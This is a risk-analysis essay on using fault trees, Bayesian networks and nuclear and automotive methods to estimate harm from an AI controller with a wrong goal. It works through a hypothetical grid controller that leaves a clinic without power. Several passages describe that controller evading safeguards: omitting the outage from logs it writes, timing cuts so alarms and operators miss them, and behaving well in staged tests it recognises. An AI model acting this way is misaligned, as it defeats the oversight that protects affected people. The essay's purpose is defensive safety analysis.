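A ceiling on the risk may satisfy an owner who wants to know whether the safeguards are good enough, but it doesn't help in choosing between two controllers. If one supplier adds a heavy penalty for power cuts to its controller's objective and another doesn't, both controllers get the same tree. Because the tree assumes the goal is wrong, neither improving the goal nor testing the improvement in trials lowers the estimated risk. The tree shows only that the risk can be lowered by reducing the controller's reach and strengthening the safeguards. This is good advice for the owner but incomplete for the supplier, who can also improve the goal.

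Everything now depends on S, and the wrong goal can return there. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's approach to AI, includes this entry among its causal factors: "Misaligned AI system selectively avoids controls". Suppose that an operator reconnects every customer on a list of power cuts, and that the controller writes the list. A controller that leaves the clinic off the list keeps its savings. S therefore has two parts:

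S = B + W

where B means that the safeguards break down and W means that the controller gets round safeguards that still work. With G and R certain, the cut sets are {B} and {W}. Better maintenance would reduce B but leave W as it was, and W can happen only because the goal is wrong.

### A command fault traced upstream

When the controller switches off a generator, the generator has a command fault, and the analyst has to trace the command back to the controller's goal, and that goal to its training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* names goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as separate causes of a wrong goal. Once the analyst writes both beneath G, G is no longer at the bottom of the tree.

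```
G: the controller's goal favours leaving the clinic without power  [OR]
├── The objective is wrong  [AND]
│   ├── O: the objective leaves out the clinic
│   └── N: reviewers do not notice
└── The objective is sound, but the controller learns another goal  [AND]
    ├── L: the controller learns to respond only to storm warnings
    └── H: trials before installation include no heatwave
```

Substituting this into the original equation gives

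T = O · N · R · S + L · H · R · S

The tree now has two minimal cut sets with four members each. Checking the objective against a list of customers can prevent the first, and running a trial in hot weather can prevent the second. O, N and H are yes-or-no events that anyone with access to the documents can check. L is still hard to check, because only a trial in the right situation will expose it.

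The longer tree can also reveal a shared cause. Let E be the event that the developers do not know that the clinic depends on the site. Then the objective leaves out the clinic, the reviewers don't notice, and nobody installs an alarm on the clinic's line. Because E causes O, N and S, the term O · N · R · S can come about as E · E · R · E, which reduces to E · R. The new cut set {E, R} has two members instead of four, and if the owners intended the reach, E alone is enough. An analyst who drew G and S as separate circles would have treated the goal and the safeguards as independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues call for more detail when an event "cannot be shown to be independent of others in the analysis".

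Some wrong goals are primary faults rather than command faults. Vesely and colleagues distinguish passive components, which only transmit a signal, from active ones, which originate or change it. Their example of a passive component is a postman, who carries a letter from one active component to another. The cost-cutting controller is like the postman, because it carried out a bad instruction as given. The storm-warning controller received a good instruction and acted on a different one. Its fault arose in training, which makes it a primary fault, like a bad weld in a tank.

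It is also unclear how far back to trace the causes. The objective may omit the clinic because the company was in a hurry, and the company may have been in a hurry because its competitors were. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that competitive pressure can make developers less cautious, and that less cautious developers face a greater risk of losing control. A site engineer can't change the competition between suppliers, but a regulator might be able to. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more fault trees that are too deep than too shallow. They note that a valve has over a hundred parts, and that an analyst who lists them all has trouble seeing the valve as a whole. A sensible place to stop is a decision that a reader of the tree can change.

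### When a basic event is honest

The best defence of the plain circle is that every basic event has causes that the tree leaves out. An analyst can reasonably write "generator fails" without listing the causes, because the owner of a power site cannot redesign a generator. Similarly, an owner who buys a controller may be unable to see the training records or change the objective, but can limit the controller's permissions and install safeguards. The events beside G in the tree represent those permissions and safeguards. The supplier should draw a separate tree with G at the top. The triangular transfer symbol, which connects a branch to its continuation on another sheet, can link the two trees.

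A circle also covers a wrong goal from any source, so the owner doesn't need to know whether the developers chose a bad objective or the controller learned the wrong goal from a good one. Because it lists no causes, it avoids the false impression of completeness that a detailed upstream branch can give. Unlike the house, it keeps G in the cut set, so the calculated risk falls when a supplier makes a wrong goal less likely.

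For this defence to work, the label has to name the behaviour and the circumstances, and the owner and supplier should agree in advance what evidence would count against G, such as a heatwave trial that the controller passes. The analyst also has to use the same event wherever the same goal appears. Suppose the site installs two copies of the controller, and the clinic loses power only if both have the goal of cutting it off. Separate circles G1 and G2 under an AND gate would make the second copy look like a safeguard. But both copies have the same training, so the correct expression is G · G, which equals G, and the second copy adds no protection.

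A circle in a fault tree marks an event whose causes are not analyzed further, so it hides the problem when the person drawing it could have analyzed them. A developer who puts "controller has a wrong goal" in a circle makes the developers' own decisions look like wear in a machine. The label is most misleading when the goal was not a mistake, because the owners knew the clinic would lose power and preferred the savings. The event should then read "owners accept that the clinic will lose power", and better training for the controller will not remove it.

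## What probability to give a wrong goal and the safeguards behind it

Even if the owner and the supplier agree on a precise label for the wrong goal, the tree gives no probability for the clinic's power cut until someone assigns a probability to that goal. For a generator, the engineer can look the number up. Vesely and colleagues reprint failure rates from the *Reactor Safety Study*, which put the chance that a complete diesel plant does not start at about 3 in 100, with a range from 1 to 10 in 100. Nobody has a table like this for goals, so an analyst who wants to finish the calculation has to guess, and may write down 1 per cent.

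### Frequency and ignorance

The probability that a diesel generator fails to start is a frequency. Cold, dirt and wear vary between machines and from day to day, so some attempts fail and most succeed. An engineer who doubts the figure can check it by starting more generators and counting the failures.

Training fixed the storm-warning controller's goal, and every copy that the supplier sells has the same one. Either all the copies have a wrong goal or none do, as with a misprint in a book's print run. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance that the controller has a wrong goal is therefore saying that they would bet 99 to 1 against it, not that one copy in 100 has it. Somebody who knew everything about the controller would replace the 1 per cent with 0 or 100.

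An analyst could still turn the 1 per cent into a frequency by counting training projects instead of copies. It would then mean that one in 100 projects of this type produces a controller with a wrong goal. This statistic would be useful, but to collect it someone would have to know the true goals of a hundred controllers from similar projects.

Engineers also have to work with failure rates they don't know precisely. Vesely and colleagues describe a Bayesian method in which the analyst starts with a *prior*, a spread of plausible values for the failure rate based on general engineering knowledge, and revises it using test results. They warn that the prior must truly represent what the analyst knows. For a generator, a poor prior does little lasting harm because the results of a few hundred starts will outweigh it.

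Experience corrects a poor prior about a goal much more slowly. Suppose the analyst gives the storm-warning flaw a 1 per cent chance. A year of mild weather leaves that figure where it was, because the flaw shows only in a heatwave. A heatwave trial is more informative. If the trial would expose the flaw 80 per cent of the time and the controller passes, the chance of a flaw becomes

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.002

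or one in 500. Repeating the trial may not help any further. If it missed the flaw because the engineers didn't make the simulated heatwave severe enough, they will miss it again every time they run the same simulation.

### A thousand copies of one controller

The distinction matters a lot when a supplier sells many copies. Suppose it installs 1,000 controllers, and the analyst gives each a 1 per cent chance of having a wrong goal. If the flaws were independent, like defects in separately built generators, about 10 sites would have a bad controller. If all the copies share one goal, either every site has a bad controller or none does.

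| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad controllers | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 or more | practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of all 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same in both columns, so an analyst who reports only the average hides the difference. If the flaws are independent, the company can expect small numbers of clinics to go dark regularly, and the neighbours of each one can lend a generator. If the flaw is shared, probably no clinic will ever go dark, but if one does, its neighbours' generators will be off too. An insurer with enough money to pay for 20 dark clinics would almost certainly survive independent flaws but would have a 1 per cent chance of ruin from a shared one.

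Real deployments mix the two types of probability. Suppose heatwaves reach 300 of the 1,000 sites in a typical year, a frequency the company can get from weather records. The company then faces a 99 per cent chance of no dark clinics and a 1 per cent chance of 300. The average is 3 a year, although no actual year would have 3.

A shared goal has one advantage: a good test of one copy tests them all. But it also makes a long clean record at many sites much weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If 1,000 independent controllers run for a year without harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below about 0.3 per cent a year. If the controllers are identical and have met the same conditions, the record amounts to one trial of one controller, and the same calculation rules out only rates above 95 per cent.

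### Safeguards against a controller that avoids them

Suppose the owner puts three safeguards behind the controller: an alarm on the clinic's line, an operator who reads the outage log, and a nightly audit. Engineers test each with outages chosen at random, and each misses one in 100. The analyst gives the wrong goal a 10 per cent chance and treats the controller's reach as certain. If everything is independent, the chance that the clinic stays without power is

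0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

or one in 10 million.

But the engineers measured those miss rates on random outages, and a controller with a wrong goal doesn't produce random outages. It keeps its savings only if nobody reconnects the clinic, so it scores best with the outages that people are least likely to notice. It might cut the power for just less time than the alarm needs to respond, or at an hour when the operator is busy. If each safeguard misses half of these outages, the result is

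0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or one in 80. That is 125,000 times the previous answer, although the safeguards are the same and still miss only 1 per cent of random outages.

Selection alone can cause a change of this size. Suppose the controller has a million ways to cut off the clinic, each with an independent one in a million chance of getting past all three safeguards. A controller that picks one at random will almost certainly be caught. However, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would work, and a controller that can predict the safeguards' responses will pick one that does.

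Fault trees can represent this. Vesely and colleagues give the probability of an AND gate as P(A) × P(B given A). With more inputs, each event must be conditional on all the ones before it. For the clinic, where G is the wrong goal and M1, M2 and M3 are the events that the safeguards miss the outage,

P = P(G) × P(M1 given G) × P(M2 given G, M1) × P(M3 given G, M1, M2)

The calculation that gives 0.0125 uses each safeguard's probability of failure given G, but it still assumes that the safeguards fail independently once the goal is wrong. If all three rely on a log that the controller writes, they will all miss an outage that is missing from the log. The last two factors are then 1, and the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. It can be at most 0.1, the probability of the wrong goal itself, if the safeguards never work against that goal.

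Cut sets with more members usually have much smaller probabilities, so analysts of large trees often calculate only those with up to three members. This standard shortcut can leave out the wrong goal, which belongs to a cut set of four when there are three safeguards. Vesely and colleagues add that analysts can select larger sets if one cause could trigger all their members. To find these sets, the analyst labels every basic event by such things as manufacturer, location, energy source and operator, and looks for cut sets whose members share a label. An analyst of the power site could add the label "depends on information from the controller", which would apply to all three safeguards.

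The analyst still needs to estimate how often a safeguard would miss what a controller with a wrong goal would do, and random tests can't provide that estimate.

### Bands, scenarios and experts

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to keep the structure of nuclear risk assessment without its failure rates. They point out that an engineer can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network in this way. They also argue that an AI system may discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody had listed. They write that, for a traditional analyst, this is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

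Their method breaks a harmful scenario into steps and multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

Assessors give each scenario a probability band, usually a factor of ten wide, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100". They record their evidence and assumptions, make their estimates separately, and then discuss large disagreements. To avoid understating the risk, the final report uses the highest estimate that an assessor still supports after the discussion.

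Bands are a sensible way to avoid false precision. Vesely and colleagues had earlier accepted estimates of a component's failure rate that were right only to the power of ten, remarking that extreme precision "is not required (and is not believed!)". But a band covers only uncertainty about a number, not a mistake about what the number depends on. The two answers for the clinic, one in 10 million and one in 80, are at least five bands apart. If the power cut could kill one person, Wisakanto and colleagues would score the first answer 0 and the second 4 on their 0-to-9 risk scale.

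To help assessors choose a band, Wisakanto and colleagues list everyday comparisons, mostly games of chance, but misplace some of them. They put rolling a double six three times in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, when the chance is 1 in 46,656. They also list a straight flush as likelier than four of a kind, when it is rarer. These errors are easy to correct, but even after that, an assessor who knows what "one in 10,000" feels like can't work out the probability of a wrong goal by counting, as they could for a poker hand.

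The safeguards, at least, could be tested. A *red team*, people who deliberately try to defeat a system's protections, could play the part of a controller with a wrong goal. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team that gets past a safety filter in 30 per cent of its attempts. An assessor can use that rate as evidence for the probability of that step. They also warn that a failed attack doesn't prove that the attack is impossible. If a red team beats the clinic's alarm half of the time, a controller of equal skill could do the same, but a more capable one might succeed more often.

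Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others that models an attack scenario by how often somebody attempts it, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much harm follows. Past attacks provide a baseline for these figures without AI. Experts then use an AI system's scores on capability tests to estimate how much the system changes each figure. A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws values from the experts' estimates thousands of times and calculates the harm for each draw, which gives a range of annual losses.

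Researchers have applied this method to cyberattacks, where the attackers are people with AI tools and there are decades of records. There is no baseline for a controller that acts on a wrong goal, so experts would have to supply all the numbers, and few people know both the industry concerned and how AI systems behave. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising for some purposes but warn of circularity, because the estimator is the same type of system as the one it assesses. A shared flaw could affect both the controller and the estimate of its risk.

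A simulation can also produce a wide range of results while ignoring dependence between its parameters. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independent parameters, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. Suppose the analyst thinks the clinic's three safeguards are equally likely to miss 1 per cent of outages each or 50 per cent each, depending on the controller's skill. If the simulation draws a separate miss rate for each safeguard, the average chance that all three miss is 0.255³, or about 0.017. If it draws the skill once and applies it to all three, the average is 0.0625, almost four times as high, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

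### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* represents the shared cause as a separate event. The network is a diagram of uncertain events joined by arrows. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. For the clinic, an arrow runs from the wrong goal to each of the three safeguards. In the tables, the goal has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, and each safeguard has a 0.5 probability of missing an outage if the goal is wrong and 0.01 if it is not.

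The network reproduces the answer of 0.0125, but an analyst can also use it in reverse. Suppose the owner stages a power cut at the clinic, and the alarm misses it. The chance that the controller has a wrong goal rises from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

After the alarm's miss, the chance that the operator will miss it too rises from about 6 per cent to 43 per cent. If the operator misses it, the chance of a wrong goal is 99.6 per cent. In a tree with independent events, the alarm's miss would not change the probability of an operator miss or a wrong goal, and the owner would only repair the alarm.

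For three safeguards, an analyst could do this on paper with Bayes' theorem, which Vesely and colleagues also teach. A network is more useful when there are dozens of events, because software can update the probabilities of all of them after one observation. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use such networks to decide whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. Crossing it would trigger a response such as a deployment pause or an audit. The network includes the defenders' measures as well as the AI system's abilities.

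Someone still has to estimate the numbers in the tables, and there can be very many of them. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. Standard networks also forbid loops, so they can't directly show a controller and a safeguard that react to each other. Updating is unreliable if the tables are wrong. If the controller can recognize a staged power cut and reports it honestly, the alarm will work in the drill whether the goal is right or wrong, and the owner learns nothing about the goal. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised the same concern about tests of AI models, which may notice that they are being evaluated.

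### Whether to quantify loss of control at all

Carlucci and colleagues argue that quantitative modelling of loss of control currently fails at every stage. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, undo or stop an AI system's changes to a company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. There is no agreed catalogue of the steps that lead to it, like the one analysts have for cyberattacks. No catastrophe of this type has happened, so there is no historical rate. They also consider tests of whether a model tends to misbehave too immature to supply inputs for the modelling.

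The lack of past catastrophes is the weakest of these reasons on its own, because Rasmussen's team also had almost no reactor accidents to count. But the team had records for pumps and valves and knew how they were connected. An analyst of loss of control has no such records and doesn't know how the parts connect. The concern about tests is also well founded, because the model behind the Hugging Face attack could behave very differently with other instructions and software. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another.

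Jackson and colleagues accept most of these difficulties. They add that a risk model can't be shown to be valid without checking it against outcomes, and the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. Because no analyst can list every scenario, they suspect that many current methods give only a lower limit on the risk. They still want numbers because regulators have to compare risks, set limits and choose among protective measures. A rule based on a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to somebody building a biological weapon, is hard to enforce consistently. They also value building the model because it reveals hidden assumptions and missing evidence before anybody enters a number.

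They suggest building several models with different assumptions and seeing where the models agree. Two models may disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the same protective measure first. At the power site, cutting the alarm's miss rate on random outages from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the estimated risk tenfold if the analyst treats the safeguards as independent of the goal, but it may do nothing against a controller that avoids the alarm. Giving the safeguards a source of information that the controller can't edit could help against such a controller, whether the chance of a wrong goal is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

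This favours keeping the two types of probability separate. A red team can give the owner some evidence about how well the safeguards work against a controller with a wrong goal, but nobody can measure the chance of the wrong goal this way. The owner can instead work out how small that chance would have to be. Suppose a regulator tolerates a one in 10,000 chance of a prolonged power cut at the clinic. If the three safeguards each independently miss half of the controller's outages, together they miss one in eight, so the chance of a wrong goal must be below 0.0001 / 0.125 = 0.0008, or one in 1,250. If they all rely on the controller's log and so miss the same half, it must be below one in 5,000. The owner can then ask the supplier for evidence that the chance is that low. If the supplier has none, the owner can reduce the controller's permissions or improve the safeguards without having to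 guess how likely the wrong goal is.

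## How nuclear and car engineers put design errors into fault trees

Nuclear engineers lacked data on design errors long before anyone asked how likely a controller is to have a wrong goal. American reactors were built with analog controls, whose electrical parts have decades of failure records. Plant owners want to replace these with computers, which are cheaper and easier to maintain, but they must first show that the plant will be at least as safe. This is hard partly because a protection system usually runs the same program on many processors, so a single mistake could stop them all. Car makers have a similar problem with cameras that misread the road even though no part has failed.

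### Unsafe control actions as events in the tree

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the U.S. Department of Energy, and the University of Pittsburgh combined fault trees with STPA, the hazard analysis method built on Leveson's accident model. STPA looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or holds them for too long or too short a time. The combined method is called RESHA, short for Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control*, applied it to a system that shuts a reactor down by dropping control rods into the core. It has seven steps:

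1. Draw the system, with its processors, sensors and connections.
2. Build a fault tree that contains only hardware failures. Here the top event is that the system does not shut the reactor down when it should.
3. Draw the control loops for each layer of redundancy and list the unsafe control actions.
4. Add the unsafe control actions that fit the top event to the tree, as basic events.
5. Add events in which one defect affects a whole group of identical processors.
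6. Find the minimal cut sets.
7. Look for the causes of the events in the smallest cut sets, and remove them.

In step 4 the analyst has to choose. An output module that orders a shutdown when nothing is wrong has given an unsafe command, since an unnecessary shutdown is costly, but that command cannot cause this top event. The commands that matter are those that never come and those that come too late. For one processor, the finished branch looks roughly like this:

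```
Processor 1 does not order a shutdown in time  [OR]
├── Its hardware breaks down
├── Its software gives no command when one is needed
├── Its software gives the command too late
├── A shared hardware fault stops all processors of this type
└── A shared software defect affects all processors of this type
```

Shorthill and colleagues found 196 unsafe control actions. The complete system had no cut set with fewer than four events, because it can shut the reactor down in four ways: through the main protection system, a separate backup system, the control room or a remote shutdown room. The main protection system alone had 13 cut sets with a single event. Each was a fault shared by identical parts, and eight were software defects that could make one of four types of processor give its command late or not at all.

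The eight software entries are partly due to the analysts' assumption that all processors of the same type run identical programs. They are still useful to a designer who can put different software on only some of the processors. Different software may not help, however. Shorthill and colleagues cite earlier work by Knight and Leveson indicating that separately written programs may not fail independently.

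The idea of merging the two methods came from HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems), which Sandia National Laboratories developed with the Electric Power Research Institute. Williams and Clark (2019) describe the method in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*. The analyst draws one diagram that combines the plant's pipes with its computer network, lists the unsafe control actions and inserts them into an ordinary fault tree. The analyst draws these actions as undeveloped events, to show that their causes still need investigating, and assigns no probabilities to the cut sets.

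Williams and Clark tried the method on an imaginary system that pumps water to two steam generators. The top event, loss of the system, requires the loss of both generators. The ordinary tree had 36 cut sets, and the combined tree had 256. Of the 256, 36 contained only hardware failures, 120 mixed hardware failures with unsafe control actions, and 100 contained only unsafe control actions. The same counts would result if each generator could be lost through 6 hardware failures or 10 unsafe control actions, giving 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, of which 6 × 6 involve only hardware and 10 × 10 only control actions. A conventional analysis would therefore miss 220 of the 256 combinations, including 100 in which no pump or valve breaks.

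Both methods require the analyst to name the controller, the command and the circumstances. "Controller disconnects the clinic during a power cut" would qualify as an unsafe control action. "Controller has a wrong goal" belongs one level further down, as one possible cause of the unsafe command.

### BAHAMAS: a probability for a design error

Idaho National Laboratory developed BAHAMAS, the Bayesian and Human-reliability-analysis-Aided Method for the reliability Analysis of Software, to estimate software failure probabilities for fault trees. It is meant for software with little test data or operating history. Under its definition, software fails when someone's use of it activates a hidden defect, which can be an error in the requirements or in the code.

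Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* that the method depends on two assumptions. The first is that software failures can be traced to human errors made during development. The second is that, without test data, a program's reliability can be predicted by comparing the quality of its development with that of similar existing programs.

The analyst picks an unsafe control action from the tree, lists its possible causes and joins them in a Bayesian network. The starting numbers come from human reliability analysis, which engineers use to estimate how often people make mistakes at work. The network combines them into the probability that the program still contains undetected faults, and a simple formula turns this into a probability of failure:

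P(failure) = φ × P(undetected faults)

φ is the probability of failure divided by the probability of undetected faults, both taken from existing programs of similar design and purpose. Suppose that such programs fail once in 10,000 uses and that their development leaves undetected faults with a probability of 0.2. Then φ is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If the new program was developed a little less carefully and its probability of faults is 0.3, its probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.00015. Even a program that certainly contains a fault would get only 0.0005, or one in 2,000, because using φ assumes that ordinary use activates a fault as rarely in the new program as in the older ones.

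In the last step, the analyst divides the total between failures of one processor and failures of several at once. The published case concerns eight processors that check the plant's measurements and call for a shutdown, two in each of four separate divisions. BAHAMAS put the probability that the software of one processor fails at 0.0001871, or about one in 5,300. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, had reported the same total a year earlier, but the two papers divide it very differently:

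| Which processors fail | Share of total, 2021 | Share of total, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 83% | 0.3% |
| Both in one division | 12% | 57% |
| All eight | 5% | 43% |

The probability that all eight processors fail together rose from about one in 118,000 to one in 12,500. The later division is more believable because the processors run the same program and so share its defects. But it came from scoring the design from A (worst) to E (best) on eight features, such as testing and safety culture, and adding up weights that Bao and colleagues had adjusted to emphasize software, and a different team could choose other weights.

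The choice had no visible effect on the result. Both papers estimate a 1.27 in a million probability that the whole system fails to shut the reactor down. In the 2022 paper, over 95 per cent of this comes from a shared mechanical fault that stops the control rods from dropping, and Bao and colleagues conclude that shared software defects do not matter much in such a redundant design. The older analog system's probability was 4.29 in a million. They describe the improvement as about 50 per cent, though their figures give 70 per cent.

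The calculation is therefore stronger evidence about this reactor design than about its software. If the backups work and do not share the software's defects, even a poor estimate for the software does little harm. The estimate is also weakest for the type of accident that concerns Leveson, because BAHAMAS only partly accounts for interactions between a digital system and the process it controls (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024).

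The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the nuclear industry's trade association, avoids estimating the probability that the software fails. The analyst assumes that the whole digital system fails and recalculates the yearly chance of core damage. If the chance rises by more than one in 1,000, the owner has to change the design. Smaller increases fall into four bands, and higher bands require stronger precautions against each way an unsafe command could arise. Bao and colleagues object that this hides much of the benefit of a good digital system. That is a drawback for an owner trying to justify an upgrade, but under this method nobody can lower the required precautions by choosing an optimistic failure probability.

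### Cars that cause harm without a fault

The car industry has separate standards for the two types of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when there is no fault.

ISO 21448 attributes such hazards to *functional insufficiencies*. The specification can be insufficient, for example if it omits what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. The car's performance can also be insufficient, as when a camera cannot see through fog. The insufficiency is always present but does harm only under a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of the driving situation that leads to the dangerous behaviour.

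An ordinary fault tree for a car doesn't include fog, because fog is not a fault. Engineers have extended the tree with an INHIBIT gate, which joins an insufficiency in the design to the condition that triggers it. The gate's output occurs only if its input occurs while an enabling condition holds. In a hypothetical car with automatic emergency braking, the insufficiency might be that the camera software sometimes misses a white trailer against a bright sky, and the triggering condition would be the presence of such a trailer.

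```
Car hits a trailer that is crossing the road  [OR]
├── Camera or brakes break down, and the car hits the trailer
└── Car meets a white trailer against a bright sky, and hits it  [INHIBIT]
    ├── input: the car meets such a trailer, and neither the
    │   driver nor luck prevents a collision
    └── condition: the software misses the trailer
```

Suppose the car meets such a trailer once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the software misses one in five. In 19 out of 20 of those cases, the driver brakes or the trailer clears the road in time. The rate of collisions with no broken part is then

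0.00001 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0000001 per hour

or one in 10 million hours. If breakdowns cause one collision in 100 million hours, the total is 1.1 in 10 million, and 91 per cent of it comes from a camera in perfect condition. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would have about 33 of these collisions a year, and an inspector would find nothing broken in 30 of them. A second identical camera would not prevent those 30, but a radar, which does not depend on the contrast between white paint and sky, could prevent many of them.

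An analyst can also swap the two inputs and put the scene in the ellipse, since the algebra is the same. Including the scene in the tree matters more than its position, because engineers can then look up how often it occurs, test the car in it, or restrict the function to roads without crossing traffic.

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. A fault tree can help only with the known ones, so the standard also requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance through long test drives.

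The storm-warning controller fits this scheme well. Its learned rule is the functional insufficiency, and a heatwave without a storm warning is the triggering condition. The cost-cutting controller fits less well because, although its specification is insufficient, its triggering condition is present every day.

### Can software have a failure probability?

The figure of one missed trailer in five looks odd for a computer program, because a program without random steps always gives the same answer to identical input. A worn brake, by contrast, may work one day and fail the next under the same conditions. Some engineers conclude that a program is either right or wrong and that a failure probability for it is meaningless.

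*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, gives the standard explanation of how a deterministic program can have a failure probability. The program always handles certain situations wrongly, but nobody can predict whether the next situation will be one of them. The failure probability is the chance that it will be. For the camera, the angle of the trailer and the brightness of the sky vary from one encounter to the next, and the software fails on about a fifth of these combinations.

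On this account, the probability of failure depends on both the program and its surroundings. The storm-warning controller would have a failure probability of zero in a region where every power cut follows a storm warning, but an identical copy in a hot region would have a substantial one. Nobody knows exactly which situations would make real software fail, so an estimate of its failure probability combines how often situations occur with the analyst's uncertainty about the program.

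Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such a probability exists but were pessimistic about measuring very small ones. They showed that if an assessor starts with no particular view and a program then runs for some period without failing, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving another period of the same length. The same difficulty applies to the camera, because to be 95 per cent confident, from test driving alone, that no-fault collisions happen less than once in 10 million hours, the maker needs about 30 million hours without one. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years to cover that, and a software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

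Leveson replies that software does not fail unless the hardware fails, and that extending the traditional methods to software has not been successful in practice. The first claim is mostly a dispute about words. Leveson's list of the ways software contributes to losses includes states and environmental conditions that the developers did not provide for. These are the marked situations in Littlewood and Strigini's argument, and the triggering conditions of ISO 21448. Leveson does not call the result a failure, because the program met its requirements. Idaho National Laboratory does, because it counts a requirements error as a defect, but the two would agree about how often the reactor overheats.

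Leveson's claim about practice is harder to dismiss. Williams and Clark's feedwater system was imaginary, and Shorthill and colleagues analyzed a representative design based on modern plants. Neither paper reports that the method found a dangerous error in a working plant, or compares its predictions with what later happened. But RESHA and HAZCADS use her STPA method to find the unsafe control actions, so her objection applies mainly to the probabilities that analysts add afterwards. BAHAMAS estimates those from the rate at which people make mistakes. That may work for errors such as a programmer skipping a test. But at Moerdijk, the Shell plant that exploded during a restart, everyone carefully acted on a belief that was no longer true, and a record of slips would not have shown how likely that was.

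Leveson also worries that engineers usually calculate failure probabilities after most of the design is finished, when requirements are expensive to change. She argues that the analysis then turns into an effort to show that the system is safe. She cites the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, where the accident report found that safety work had concentrated on demonstrating safety instead of looking for unsafe features. An early hazard analysis without probabilities avoids some of this pressure. A failure probability is still useful once the design exists, for example in deciding whether the car needs a radar.

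### When the system selects its own situations

Bao and colleagues mention a suggestion to apply their framework to nearly autonomous control systems that use machine-learning models of a plant. The methods for finding events should carry over to some extent, since an unsafe command is unsafe whether a programmer wrote the rule behind it or a network learned it. The probabilities, however, depend on the assumption that the system does not choose which situations it meets. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is usually true for reactors and cameras.

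A protection system does not affect when a pipe bursts, and a camera does not affect which lorries cross the road. But suppose the car maker adds a route planner that learns from journey times. The car slows down for every trailer it detects, even one that will clear the road in time. When the camera misses a trailer, the car keeps its speed and usually gets through the junction sooner. The planner has no information about trailers, but it learns that junctions near a certain lorry depot are quick on bright days and sends cars there.

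If the car now meets a white trailer against a bright sky once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 100,000, collisions without a component fault rise a hundredfold, from 30 a year across the fleet to 3,000. The camera still misses one trailer in five, and the planner returns the fastest routes, as its makers intended. The analyst wrongly estimated the frequency of the scene from ordinary drivers, who have no reason to seek it out.

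Littlewood and Strigini's definition still applies in this example. The car has a failure probability, which engineers could measure by counting encounters while the planner is choosing the routes. But the figure is valid only for that version of the planner. Each time the planner learns, or its developers give it a wider choice of roads, the old figure may be wrong even if the camera is unchanged.

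BAHAMAS has the same problem in its ratio φ. For reactor software, φ is small partly because ordinary operation rarely activates a hidden fault. An optimizer that scores better in the faulty situations will steer toward them, so a ratio estimated from older programs is unreliable. BAHAMAS also assumes that faults come from human slips, which is doubtful for a trained system. The storm-warning controller learned the wrong rule from accurate records and a sound objective. Someone could have noticed that the records included no heatwaves, but an estimate of how often people make slips is little help in predicting what a network will learn from correct data.

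The Nuclear Energy Institute's approach depends less on these assumptions because it does not need to know how often a faulty situation occurs, but it needs a different adjustment. For a protection system, assuming complete failure covers the case in which the reactor is not shut down. But if the power site's controller failed completely, it would stop giving commands, and staff would soon notice. A controller with a wrong goal could do more harm by disconnecting the clinic and leaving it off the list of power cuts. To set a safe upper limit on the damage, analysts therefore have to assume the most harmful commands that the controller's permissions allow, including combinations of commands that are harmless separately.

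## Analysing the control loops around an AI system

STPA gives an analyst a procedure for finding the most harmful commands that a controller could give. Nuclear engineers have used it to find unsafe control actions for their fault trees, but it is also a complete hazard analysis in four steps. The analyst applies these steps to the people who supervise a machine as well as to the machine. At the power site, the analyst asks how harm could come from the operator's commands to the controller and from the controller's commands to the generators.

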